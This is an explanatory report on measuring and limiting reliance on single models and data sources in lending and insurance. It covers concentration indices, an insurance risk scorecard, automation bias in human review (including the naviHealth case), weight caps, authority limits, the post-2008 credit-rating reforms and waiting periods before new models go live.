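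For most companies the Herfindahl index is the better choice, because dividing by ln *n* can make entropy misleading. A company that relies equally on two models has an entropy of 1, and so does a company that relies equally on ten, although their Herfindahl indices are 0.5 and 0.1. Entropy also depends on how many models the company lists. If the three-model company adds a fourth model that nobody uses, its entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.57, as though it had become more concentrated, while its Herfindahl index stays at 0.55. If a company has only one model, the formula divides by zero, so the company has to set its entropy to 0 itself.

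The example lender has an entropy of 0.48 and a Herfindahl index of 0.68, equivalent to about one and a half equally influential models. Neither number measures the models' total influence. A company whose only model changes one decision in a hundred would have a Herfindahl index of 1, the worst possible, although people make nearly all its decisions unaided. The lender should therefore report the $10 million total beside the index.

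### The ten-factor scorecard

Model entropy is one of ten factors in a scorecard that the working party designed for insurers. A company rates itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on each factor. It multiplies each rating by the factor's weight, adds the results and divides the total by 5, which gives a score between 0 and 100. The last two columns show the ratings of the paper's fictional company in two successive years.

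| Factor | Weight | What the company rates | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 7 | Share of data from reliable, first-hand sources | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | 9 | Share of data without the level of detail the model needs | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | 14 | Model entropy | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | 9 | Share of models chosen for scientific merit and fitness, not price or convenience | 3 | 2 |
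| Model market | 11 | Share of models with fewer than three possible suppliers | 5 | 3 |
| Autopilot process | 10 | Share of key model reports that arrive too often for anyone to review | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric error checking | 7 | Chance that someone carefully checks a normal-looking decision | 4 | 4 |
| Control of the modelling process | 5 | Share of modelling under documented controls | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | 14 | How evenly the insurer's business covers different kinds of risk | 3 | 4 |
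| Market competition | 14 | Share of business where prices can fall over 30% below the technically justified price | 3 | 3 |

The weighted ratings add up to 308 in the first year and 289 in the second, so the score falls from 61.6 to 57.8.

Most of the improvement came from outside the company. In the first year it had essentially one possible supplier. By the second, other vendors had released models suitable for 40% of its business, which alone lowered the score by 4.4 points, more than the net fall of 3.8. New suppliers help because they make the main model easier to replace, but the company still relied on that model as heavily as before, and its model diversity rating did not change.

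Another reason the score is a poor measure of one company's concentration is that the working party built it to estimate how much a company's modelling practices add to the risk of the whole insurance market. It therefore includes factors such as price competition. If the fictional company dropped its two minor models and used the main one for everything, its score would rise by only 5.6 points. A company that wants to know its own concentration should look at the model diversity line rather than the total.

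The working party would have liked to derive the weights from records of past failures, but too few records existed. It combined three other kinds of evidence:

- Experts gave their opinions in a *Delphi* exercise, in which each person answers a questionnaire, sees the group's answers and reasons, and then revises their own.
- Researchers simulated how insurers use models and estimated how much each factor changed the risk to the market.
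- A pilot experiment tested how real underwriters, the people who price insurance, respond to a model's output.

In the experiment, underwriters estimated expected losses with and without the model's output, and with and without market prices. The insurer, later known as MS Amlin, says the underwriters relied on the model less than the researchers had feared and tended to ignore market prices. It gives no numbers, so these results help little in judging the weights.

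The exact weights may not matter much, though. The working party cites research showing that equal weights often work well if experts have picked sensible factors. If all ten factors had a weight of 10, the fictional company's score would drop from 60 to 56, almost the same fall as before.

### The warning against comparing scores

The working party advises companies not to use the scorecard to make decisions or to compare themselves with one another, since two companies with the same score may face quite different risks. It also says that using the score for regulation "would definitely be unwise", even if the statistics behind it were perfect. Its reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people try to hit a target for it.

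Model entropy would be easy to manipulate. A company could improve its rating without becoming any safer by counting the three modules of one model as three models, or by giving half of its unimportant decisions to a cheap second model and weighting all decisions equally.

The paper's foreword, by Simon Beale, then Amlin's chief underwriting officer, is less cautious and describes a scorecard that companies and regulators can use to monitor and manage risk. The warning in the main text is more convincing because it explains what would go wrong. Sandberg, one of the paper's contributors, takes a similar view in a short article, *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015). He thinks the score matters less than looking for bad habits, such as basing decisions on a single model or discouraging employees from speaking up.

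No insurer appears to have reported using the scorecard. When MS Amlin returned to the subject after hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, it described the underwriting experiment and called for more research, but did not mention any use of the scorecard. Some companies may have used it privately, as the working party recommended. Nobody has published evidence that companies with better scores suffer fewer failures, so the scorecard is best treated as a list of questions.

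### When a better index means worse decisions

Neither entropy nor the Herfindahl index measures how good the models are. If the example lender split its applications equally between its current credit score and the less accurate alternative, model entropy for those two scores would rise from 0 to the maximum of 1, even though the lender would make 150 more wrong decisions a year. The change in model diversity would improve the lender's total on the working party's scorecard by 14 points, the most any one factor can improve it.

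The scorecard's "model shopping" factor is a partial safeguard because it penalises companies for choosing models on grounds other than merit, but it has a weight of 9, against 14 for diversity. A company can protect itself better by listing each model's error rate beside its share of influence. A large share may be sensible for the most accurate model but needs an explanation if the model is mediocre.

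Insurance regulators face the same problem. Cundy, in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, quotes the European Union's insurance authority as saying that the number of models cannot be the only standard and that quality must remain central. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority told him that it uses stress tests, which include less common models, to check whether an insurer relies too much on one vendor's model. A company could do something similar by running its existing business through a rival model. If the results barely differ, the choice of model matters less than its share of influence suggests, although both models could be wrong in the same way.

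A company's own index also can't measure how concentrated its industry is. In Bermuda in 2024, 50% of insurers used AIR's as their only vendor model and 36.7% used RMS's. About 41% of insurers also had models of their own. Most insurers' use of vendor models was therefore completely concentrated, but the industry's was split fairly evenly between the two. If every insurer had used both models equally, each would have had a perfect entropy score, but a fault in either model would have affected all of them.

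Industry-wide concentration matters to a company because its competitors, customers and reinsurers may all get into trouble at once. Heinrich and Sabuco (2019), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, found that too few risk models led to more defaults and lower profits across their simulated market. Cundy reports that 20% more insurers survived with four models than with one. These simulation results concern the number of models in a market, so they don't show that any one company should use four.

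### Tracing suppliers' suppliers

An inventory can also list one model under several names. Suppose the three models in the working party's example are AI tools from three vendors, and all three send their requests to the same language model. Counting the tools separately, the company would calculate an entropy of 0.72 and a Herfindahl index of 0.55. At the level of the language model, the correct figures are 0 and 1, because a bad update to that model could affect every answer and its withdrawal could stop all three tools.

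A mistake in one vendor's instructions or data would still affect only that vendor's tool. The company therefore needs to calculate the index separately by tool, by underlying model, and by data supplier. If the example lender discovers that the vendor of its collections model builds it entirely from the credit bureau's files, the bureau's share of influence rises from 82% to 90%, and the Herfindahl index rises from 0.68 to 0.82.

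Cloud hosting also belongs on the list, in the column for operational dependence. An outage at a shared host can stop several tools at once, but hosting doesn't normally affect the answers they give.

To trace these links, the company has to ask each vendor which language models, data suppliers and cloud hosts it uses, and which it would switch to in an emergency. It should date the answers, because a vendor can change its underlying model without changing the product's name. It should also ask for notice of such changes, or the inventory will go out of date.

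Hidden overlap is probably common. Insurance Day's *AI model homogenisation ‘could create systemic risk’* notes that only a handful of underlying models power most AI tools. It also reports a warning from George Marcotte, chief strategy officer at the consultancy Accenture, that these tools could make underwriting too uniform.

Many financial companies know little about the AI systems they buy. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) is the Bank's fourth survey of the subject, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that companies consider most important. A Chinese summary of the findings, *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that only 24% of companies said they understood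 these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. About 100 companies responded, and they reported on themselves, so the real level of understanding could be lower.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers. That figure covered all uses, including trivial ones, so comparing it with the 53% does not show that outsourcing has risen.

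The surveys also show which layers are most concentrated. In 2024, the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that companies named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, according to *BoE/FCA*, a note by the law firm CMS. In 2026, three suppliers had 79% of the cloud and computing relationships, 凤凰网 reports. These percentages are based on the number of business relationships, so a model that takes meeting notes counts as much as one that approves loans. A company can use them to decide where to look for shared suppliers, but it still has to work out its own shares of influence.

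Insurers at Lloyd's of London are at an earlier stage. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA, 2026) received 39 responses to a survey on managing AI risk, from businesses with over 60% of the market's capacity. Only 54% had made a named person or team responsible for each AI system, which is hard to do without a list of systems, and 36% had not fully defined who was accountable. Respondents were relatively unworried about insurers all behaving alike. The association suggests this is because insurers still use AI mostly for tasks such as summarising reports, and warns that their behaviour could become correlated if the same vendors' models come to dominate. The most common safeguard was human review, which 62% of respondents required for AI outputs and decisions.

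## Does a human reviewer limit the model's influence?

The 62% of Lloyd's respondents who require human review rely on the reviewer to notice when the model is wrong and overrule it. Reviewers can fail at either step, and when they do overrule a model, they are often wrong.

### Why reviewers go along with a model

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of resulting mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, like a pilot who trusts the cockpit display and stops looking for other signs of trouble. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, like a doctor who orders an unnecessary test. The studies reviewed in the paper found that people relied on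 machines too much when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when they had to answer to others for their decisions.

*Anchoring* can affect even a reviewer who checks carefully. The first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it. An underwriter who sees a 10% risk of default before she opens the file may settle on 8% when she would otherwise have said 4%.

Volume makes careful checking harder. If an underwriter at the fictional example lender has 40 files to finish in eight hours, she has 12 minutes for each. A lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna alleges a more extreme pace, with the company's doctors denying claims in batches, at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

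Reviewers also have a personal reason to agree. Departing from the model usually requires a written justification, while following it requires none. If an override turns out badly, the reviewer gets the blame, but if the model was wrong, she can say that she followed procedure. Suppose that she simply wants to avoid trouble. For a yes-or-no decision, she will override only if:

**chance that the model is wrong > (B + C) / (A + B)**

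Here A is the blame for following a wrong recommendation, B is the blame for overriding a right one, and C is the trouble of writing the justification. If A and B are equal and C is zero, the reviewer overrides the model whenever she thinks its recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If A is 1, B is 3 and C is 0.4, the threshold rises from 50% to 85%, so she approves a recommendation that she believes is 80% likely to be wrong.

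### The naviHealth targets

Managers can make these personal consequences more or less severe through the targets they set. The best-documented example is naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care for health insurers. Its patients have left hospital and have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

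naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier ones and forecasts how long they will need to stay. Nurses and therapists called care coordinators then follow the patient's progress. They can approve more days, but only a physician called a medical director can refuse them. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) puts the current staff at about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. It states that the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

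Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT gave a different account in 2023, in articles on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They obtained internal documents with instructions for coordinators to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast length in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Former employees said that managers questioned anyone who departed from the forecast, and that they could lose their jobs for missing the target. naviHealth fired one of them, Amber Lynch, who said it was for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this one.

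The target applied to the combined stays of all a coordinator's patients. If nH Predict forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, the target allowed 101. If one patient needed an extra week, the other nine would have to stay a total of six days less than forecast to meet the target. The total included people who went home early or returned to hospital, which made the target somewhat easier to meet.

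Coordinators could therefore disagree with the forecast for one patient, but not for their patients as a whole. If the forecasts were generally too short, a coordinator who corrected for this would keep missing the target. This is a serious flaw in a safeguard, because a company most needs its reviewers to catch errors that affect every case.

UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to use it that way. A spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons if an employee missed the target, and that it did not apply to any individual patient's care.

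By the company's own account, the forecast still has some influence. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators use it to help set when they review each patient's case, although they remain responsible for the schedule. If nH Predict forecasts 17 days for a patient, the coordinator might review the case on day 17 instead of day 25. A physician might then refuse further payment without seeing the forecast, but the forecast would still have affected when the payments stopped.

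There is also some evidence that physicians relied on the forecast directly. STAT obtained the records of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a broken shoulder and a forecast of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that number when arguing that she no longer qualified for care. Her case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and she had a different insurer, so it doesn't disprove what UnitedHealth says about its own plans. In 2021 coordinators complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints.

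Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. A judge dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes measuring damages partly by how much customers overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review.

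In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines coordinators and medical directors. These could show how much the targets mattered. The order leaves open whether nH Predict decided coverage. It also cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealthcare began using both at the same time, the figure can't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of naviHealth's other practices.

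The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue as a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Reviewers who caught the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues found much better results at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. For the families most at risk of having a child removed, workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

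A technical fault then made some scores wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of the family's real history. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the workers' decisions. Their data covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool came into use.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports before and after it arrived, but they chose different families. Among families whose correct score called for a supervisor's approval, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

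They also corrected many of its errors. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low, and only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because after the visits social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others investigated in that range.

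Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated families with these scores less often than families with correct scores, but only when the displayed score was near the top of the scale. When the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval to drop a case, workers still investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families for whom it required approval.

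Unlike many reviewers, these workers knew what the caller had said, could look up the family's true history, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers were analysing past decisions, so they could not test which of these advantages mattered. New staff who have always worked with a score may not do as well.

The study also measured errors against the model's own corrected score, so it is better evidence about catching bad data than about catching mistakes the model makes when it is working as designed.

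The workers do not seem to have realised that the tool was broken. In terms of the exposure formula, they reduced the number of wrong decisions per day but not the number of days until someone fixed the fault.

### When overrides make decisions worse

Most research on overrides is less favourable to the reviewer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most judges who overrode a bail algorithm did worse than the algorithm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who more often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, judged mainly by how long the new employees stayed. Managers may care about other qualities too, so this result is slightly weaker evidence against overruling the test.

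Some of these overrides may come from *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore a model after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where an expert could find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, such as who will reoffend or do well on a course. Even the best forecasts of behaviour are often wrong, so people see the model make mistakes and trust their own judgment instead, although their judgment is wrong more often. Lending and hiring decisions depend on forecasts of this kind.

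The same reviewer can accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, participants followed most of the wrong advice, yet about two thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice. They would have been right in 75% of trials if they had accepted all the advice, but with their overrides they were right in at most 64%.

Experiments with language models have more often found that people follow the model too readily, as Shaw and Nave's chatbot users did. In the later experiment, where the model was usually wrong, even people paid for correct answers did worse than people without a model, so a company can't expect accuracy bonuses alone to solve the problem.

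It is difficult to improve on a good model's decisions by overriding them. The example lender receives 10,000 applications a year, and its score leads to the wrong decision on 5% of them. If underwriters overrode 1,000 recommendations at random, they would correct 50 mistakes and make 950 new ones. To break even, they would have to be right in half of their overrides, which means choosing cases where the score is wrong ten times as often as usual.

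The break-even point is lower when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. If failing to investigate a dangerous home is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, a call worker who investigates despite a low score breaks even by being right in one of every 11 overrides.

Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky that found judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Their own study, in Allegheny County, found no sign that overrides widened racial gaps.

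A company that presses its reviewers to override more often will reduce the model's influence, but its decisions will probably get worse. Following the model isn't always better, though. In Dane County, the judge deciding alone did better than automatically following the score would have. The sensible aim is to raise the share of overrides that are correct.

### Designing a better review

A company can ask reviewers to **decide before they see the model's output**. This protects their first judgment from anchoring, but they may still defer to the model afterwards. The example lender's underwriters record their own decision first, yet they switch to the model's answer in 81% of disagreements.

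The lender could show disputed files to a second underwriter, who would see both answers without knowing which came from the model. Neither answer would then be the default, and choosing the first underwriter's would need no special justification. Underwriters initially disagree with the score in 43% of cases, so this would require 4,300 extra reviews a year. The lender might do it only for its largest loans.

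**Planting known errors** tests whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose the lender plants 50 wrong scores and its underwriters catch 30, or 60%. Over the same period, they also catch 60 genuine errors. If those were as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 100 genuine errors in total, and the underwriters missed about 40.

This estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. The lender should include scores that are too high as well as too low, since the Allegheny workers were much better at catching the low ones. It should also include some surprising scores that are correct, because otherwise an underwriter who overrides everything will get full marks. It must remove the planted scores before they affect a real applicant.

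**Checking a random sample of normal-looking cases** finds errors that nobody has complained about. People tend to investigate only results that look odd, so the insurance working party's scorecard includes a question about such checks under "asymmetric error checking".

The naviHealth lawsuit shows how little complaints can reveal. Potter explains that the 90% error rate critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, if 10,000 patients were denied care, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 denials might be just as bad, or they might be much sounder, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

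Checking a random sample of 300 of those denials would largely settle the matter. If the auditors found that 60 were wrong, the true share of wrong denials would probably be between 15% and 25%. The auditors should work from the full file without seeing the forecast or the original decision, since either could sway their judgment.

Finally, a company can **let reviewers override the model only when they have information it lacks**. An underwriter could then overrule the score because an applicant has just lost his job, but not because she thinks his income should count for more. This should prevent many of the overrides that make decisions worse.

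The rule works only if managers accept good reasons. According to STAT, a naviHealth training document told coordinators that if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, they should reply that the forecast already compared similar patients. The document included the question "Why would this patient be any different?", which is fair if the answer can change the outcome. But an association of nursing homes told the Senate about a patient whose doctor had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the forecast of 13.2 days. The insurer did not pay for the extra days.

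The rule also needs an exception for bad data. In Allegheny County, the model's inputs were supposed to include the family's history, so a strict ban on reconsidering information the model already had would have stopped workers from correcting the faulty scores. Reviewers need access to the original records to spot such errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the records.

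The company should record the reason for each override and look for patterns. If several underwriters report in the same week that the score has missed obvious late payments, the data feed is probably broken. The lender can then stop using the score for everyone, including applicants whose incorrect scores no underwriter noticed.

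## What limits can be set on a single model or source?

A company can set limits on a model that apply to every case, whereas a reviewer limits its influence only when they notice something wrong. Most of these limits have drawbacks when the model is working properly, and staff under pressure can find ways around all of them.

### Capping a model's weight

When a formula combines several models, a company can cap the weight on any one of them. Suppose the fictional example lender has two models that estimate each applicant's risk of default. Both are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero, and their errors are independent of each other. The better model is typically off by 1 percentage point and the other by 2. The usual measure of accuracy is the *error variance*, which for an unbiased model is its average squared error. It is 1 for the better model and 4 for the other.

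If the better model has a weight of *w*, then:

**error variance of the combined estimate = w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4**

The best weight for the good model is 0.8, which gives an error variance of 0.8. Capping that weight at 0.5 gives both models equal weight and raises the variance to 1.25, which is 56% higher. The lender would do better using the good model alone, with a variance of 1, than under this cap.

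The cap helps if the better model develops a fault. Suppose its estimates become *b* points too high for every applicant and nobody notices. This adds *w*²*b*² to the average squared error, which is 0.64*b*² without the cap and 0.25*b*² with it. The capped formula is more accurate once *b* exceeds about 1.07 points, barely more than the model's ordinary error.

But the cap applies all the time, and it increases the lender's error when the fault is absent. When the fault is a bias of 3 points, the cap lowers the average squared error from 6.56 to 3.5. Over the long run, the cap reduces the average squared error only if such a fault is present more than about 13% of the time.

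A milder cap is better value, because its cost grows with the square of the distance from the best weight.

| Weight on the better model | Average squared error, both models working | Average squared error, bias of 3 | Share of time the fault must be present for the cap to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no cap) | 0.80 | 6.56 | – |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 5.26 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 4.24 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.50 | 13% |

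To enforce a cap, the lender should store the weights where the model's developers can't change them on their own, and log each model's estimate alongside the combined estimate.

Even with a low weight, a model can have a lot of influence. If the second model gives nearly every applicant a risk of about 5%, the first will still determine who ranks above whom, even at a weight of 0.5. The second model may also use the first one's output as an input, or managers may adjust the result after the formula has run, as happened with Zillow's add-ons. The lender should therefore measure the flip rate again after introducing a cap, to check whether it has fallen.

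### When faster detection is the better purchase

The share of time that a fault is present depends on how often it occurs and how long it lasts. If the 3-point fault occurs once every 500 working days (about two years) and lasts 30 working days, it is present 6% of the time, and a cap of 0.5 loses more than it saves.

If the fault lasts 100 days, it is present 20% of the time, and the cap lowers the average squared error from 1.95 to 1.70. If the lender instead leaves the weights alone and finds the fault in 50 days, the error falls to 1.38. Finding it in five days lowers the error to 0.86. Finding it in 78 days would lower the error as much as the cap does.

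The second model can help detect faults even if it has no weight in the formula. While both models are working, the average difference between their estimates should be close to zero. Over a day's 40 applications, chance would typically move that average by about 0.35 points, so the lender could easily spot a 3-point shift by evening, without waiting for any loans to default. This works only if the fault affects one model and not the other.

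So for frequent decisions, detecting errors faster usually helps more than setting a cap. Caps suit rare, large decisions, where a bias can take years to detect. If the lender's directors compare two economic forecasts of the same accuracy once a year, they would need about five years to tell a 3-point bias from ordinary disagreement. A cap may also make sense for a company that could not survive even a short period of large errors.

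### Authority limits

An *authority limit* is a fixed bound on what a model may do without further approval. The example lender could set four kinds of authority limit for the small loans it approves automatically.

| Limit by | Example | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | No loan above $5,000 | Split a $10,000 loan in two |
| Volume | No more than 30 approvals a day | Run a second copy of the model with its own count |
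| Speed | No more than 10 approvals an hour | Bundle several loans into one request |
| Range | Interest rates between 8% and 20% | Add a fee that the limit doesn't cover |

Value and volume limits each reduce one factor in the exposure formula. A speed limit gives staff time to react before a faulty model has used up its daily allowance. A range limit blocks absurd outputs but misses moderate errors. For example, it would miss a fault that made the lender charge 12% instead of 15%, because both rates are within the range.

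A separate program between the model and the payment system should enforce the limits. It would add up each borrower's totals across every copy of the model and hold anything over the limit until a named person approves it. If the model can write code or change settings, its account must not have permission to edit that program.

The program should count commitments rather than completed deals, because deals already agreed still close after a pause, as Zillow's did. A limit of 40 purchases a day would have held Zillow to about 3,700 houses in the third quarter of 2021, when it bought 9,680.

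But Zillow's managers had decided to buy homes faster, so they would probably have raised a volume limit. A company is most likely to reach such a limit when business seems to be going well, which is also when managers most want to lift it. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales should have to approve any increase, and the increase should expire unless that person renews it.

### Second sources and disagreements

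A company can require a second source for its largest decisions. The example lender might require a second bureau's file for every loan above $20,000. If 500 applicants a year request loans that large and each file costs $10, the rule costs $5,000 a year, which is less than the loss from three wrong decisions.

Staff can avoid the rule by keeping loans just under $20,000. If the lender's records show 60 loans between $19,000 and $20,000 but only five between $20,000 and $21,000, staff are probably doing this. The rule also offers less protection if the second bureau shares a supplier with the first.

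Another rule is to refer a case to a senior underwriter whenever two sources disagree by more than a set amount. With the lender's two risk models, a threshold of 4.5 points would lead to about two referrals among each day's 40 applications when both models are working, assuming their errors follow a bell curve. If the better model developed the 3-point bias, the number would rise to about ten.

The daily count therefore matters as much as the individual cases. A senior underwriter who only corrects ten files leaves the fault in place for the other 30 applicants, much as the call workers in Allegheny County did.

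When a backlog builds suddenly, managers may also be tempted to raise the threshold, which hides the fault. The lender should decide in advance what happens to disputed cases while they wait. If the main model's answer takes effect after a day, underwriters can let it decide every disputed case by doing nothing.

### Decisions and scenarios without the model

A company can limit the damage from a fault by reserving some decisions for people who don't see the model's output, but this is expensive. Suppose the example lender decides 20% of its applications without the score and makes five more mistakes per 100 of those decisions. That is 100 extra wrong decisions a year, or $200,000. The possible exposure from a 30-day fault falls by 20%, from $840,000 to $672,000. The lender would break even only if it had more than one such fault a year.

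Hiding the score in a smaller share of cases, here 5%, is easier to justify because it lets the lender measure the score's influence and gives underwriters practice in judging without it. Software should choose these cases at random, since staff would otherwise pick the easy ones. It should also block access to the score, because unsure underwriters may look it up.

Scenarios can help limit losses that the model can't predict. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party includes "model independent scenario analyses" in its guidelines for insurers. The example lender could describe a bad event and work out the loss directly from its loan records. Suppose 900 of its 6,000 borrowers work for the same employer. If that employer closed and half of them defaulted, at a loss of $2,000 each, the lender would lose $900,000. The credit score wouldn't reflect this risk, because it is calculated separately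 for each borrower. The directors could then limit total lending to any one employer's staff.

People can undermine the scenario exercise by choosing mild events, or by using only events that are likely according to the model. Scenario writers should therefore not see the model's loss estimates until they have finished.

### Credit ratings after 2008

The largest attempt to reduce reliance on one kind of source followed the 2008 financial crisis. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors relied on these grades when they bought securities backed by American mortgages, and many of the grades were badly wrong. An official inquiry found that the "crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies", as quoted in a commissioner's statement published by the US securities regulator (SEC, 2023).

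Governments had encouraged reliance on credit ratings by writing them into their rules. If a bond's rating fell below a threshold, many investors might have to sell it or put up more collateral at the same time, which made a crisis worse. Regulators call this a "cliff effect".

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, responded with its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010). These recommendations aimed to end "mechanistic" reliance, in which an investor acts on a credit rating without making any assessment of its own, but allowed ratings to remain one input among others.

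The principles suggested similar limits. Regulators could make banks assess all their large exposures themselves, or cap the share of a portfolio that relied solely on ratings. They could also require banks to hold more capital against investments they had not assessed. This last measure would make reliance more expensive without capping it, so a bank could go on relying on ratings wherever its own assessment would cost more than holding the extra capital. Under the principles, investors should also not use a downgrade as an automatic trigger for large collateral calls.

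The FSB warned that banks might grade their investments higher than the agencies did, which would satisfy the rule but make the assessments worse. It also thought hard limits might be difficult to introduce quickly. It accepted that small banks could not assess everything, and asked them to concentrate on the exposures that could materially affect their results.

American law was more sweeping. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its regulations and substitute another standard. The Federal Reserve alone identified 46 such references, according to UNSW's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*. The SEC did not finish until June 2023, when it replaced ratings in two trading rules with a standard based on credit risk models, so those rules still depend on models, though of a different kind.

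Progress elsewhere was slow too. The FSB's interim review (2013) listed three obstacles: private contracts still referred to ratings, good alternatives were hard to find, and smaller firms struggled to build their own systems. Its final review (2014) found that progress was significant but more work was needed. Central Banking's *FSB issues peer review on ‘uneven' progress to end credit ratings reliance* reports the FSB's warning that countries might switch to "mechanistic reliance on a very limited number of alternative measures".

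The use of ratings in private contracts has grown. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* analysed the mandates of bond funds, which set out what a fund's manager may buy. The share of American funds whose mandates referred to ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. Among European funds, it rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021.

The study offers three possible explanations. Most bond funds hold ordinary corporate and government debt, where ratings had not failed as badly as they had for mortgage securities. Competition may push managers to promise investors clear limits on risk. And ratings may persist because everyone already uses them, which makes them convenient for comparing funds.

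The second explanation suggests that limiting one party's authority can give another party more influence. Investors want to restrict a fund manager to highly rated bonds because they can't watch every purchase, but this gives more influence to the rating agencies, which decide which bonds qualify. A company creates the same problem when it uses an outside score to limit what its staff or software can do.

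The mandates do seem to affect what funds hold. Funds limited to "investment grade" bonds, the safer category, held 96% of their corporate bond portfolios in them, while funds that didn't mention ratings held 60%. Some of that gap must reflect the different strategies the funds had chosen anyway. The study also doesn't measure how many decisions the ratings change, because a manager can do careful research and still stay within the mandate.

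Section 939A could remove ratings from government rules, but it gave investors no other measure that was as cheap and widely understood. Similarly, a company that bans a popular data source without providing a substitute can expect staff to keep consulting it unofficially or to rely just as uncritically on the next one.

### Waiting before using a new model

A waiting period gives people time to test a new model before it influences decisions. Suppose the example lender buys a new score that would reduce wrong decisions from 5% to 4% of applications. Waiting 14 working days delays that benefit for 560 applications, which means about six more wrong decisions, at a cost of $11,200. If the new score were faulty and had a flip rate of 35%, using it over those 14 days could cost up to $392,000. The wait is worthwhile if the chance of such a serious fault is more than about 3% and the tests would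 find it. If only a quarter of the changed decisions were wrong, the break-even chance would be about 11%.

AI developers have a particular reason to wait, because they use their models to build the next ones. Fudan University, summarising figures from Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's internal repositories as of May 2026, up from below 10% before early 2025. Engineers might have written much of that code the same way without Claude, only more slowly, so the figures don't show how much Claude changed it. But a model that writes most of a company's code could pass a flaw on to its successor in many places at once.

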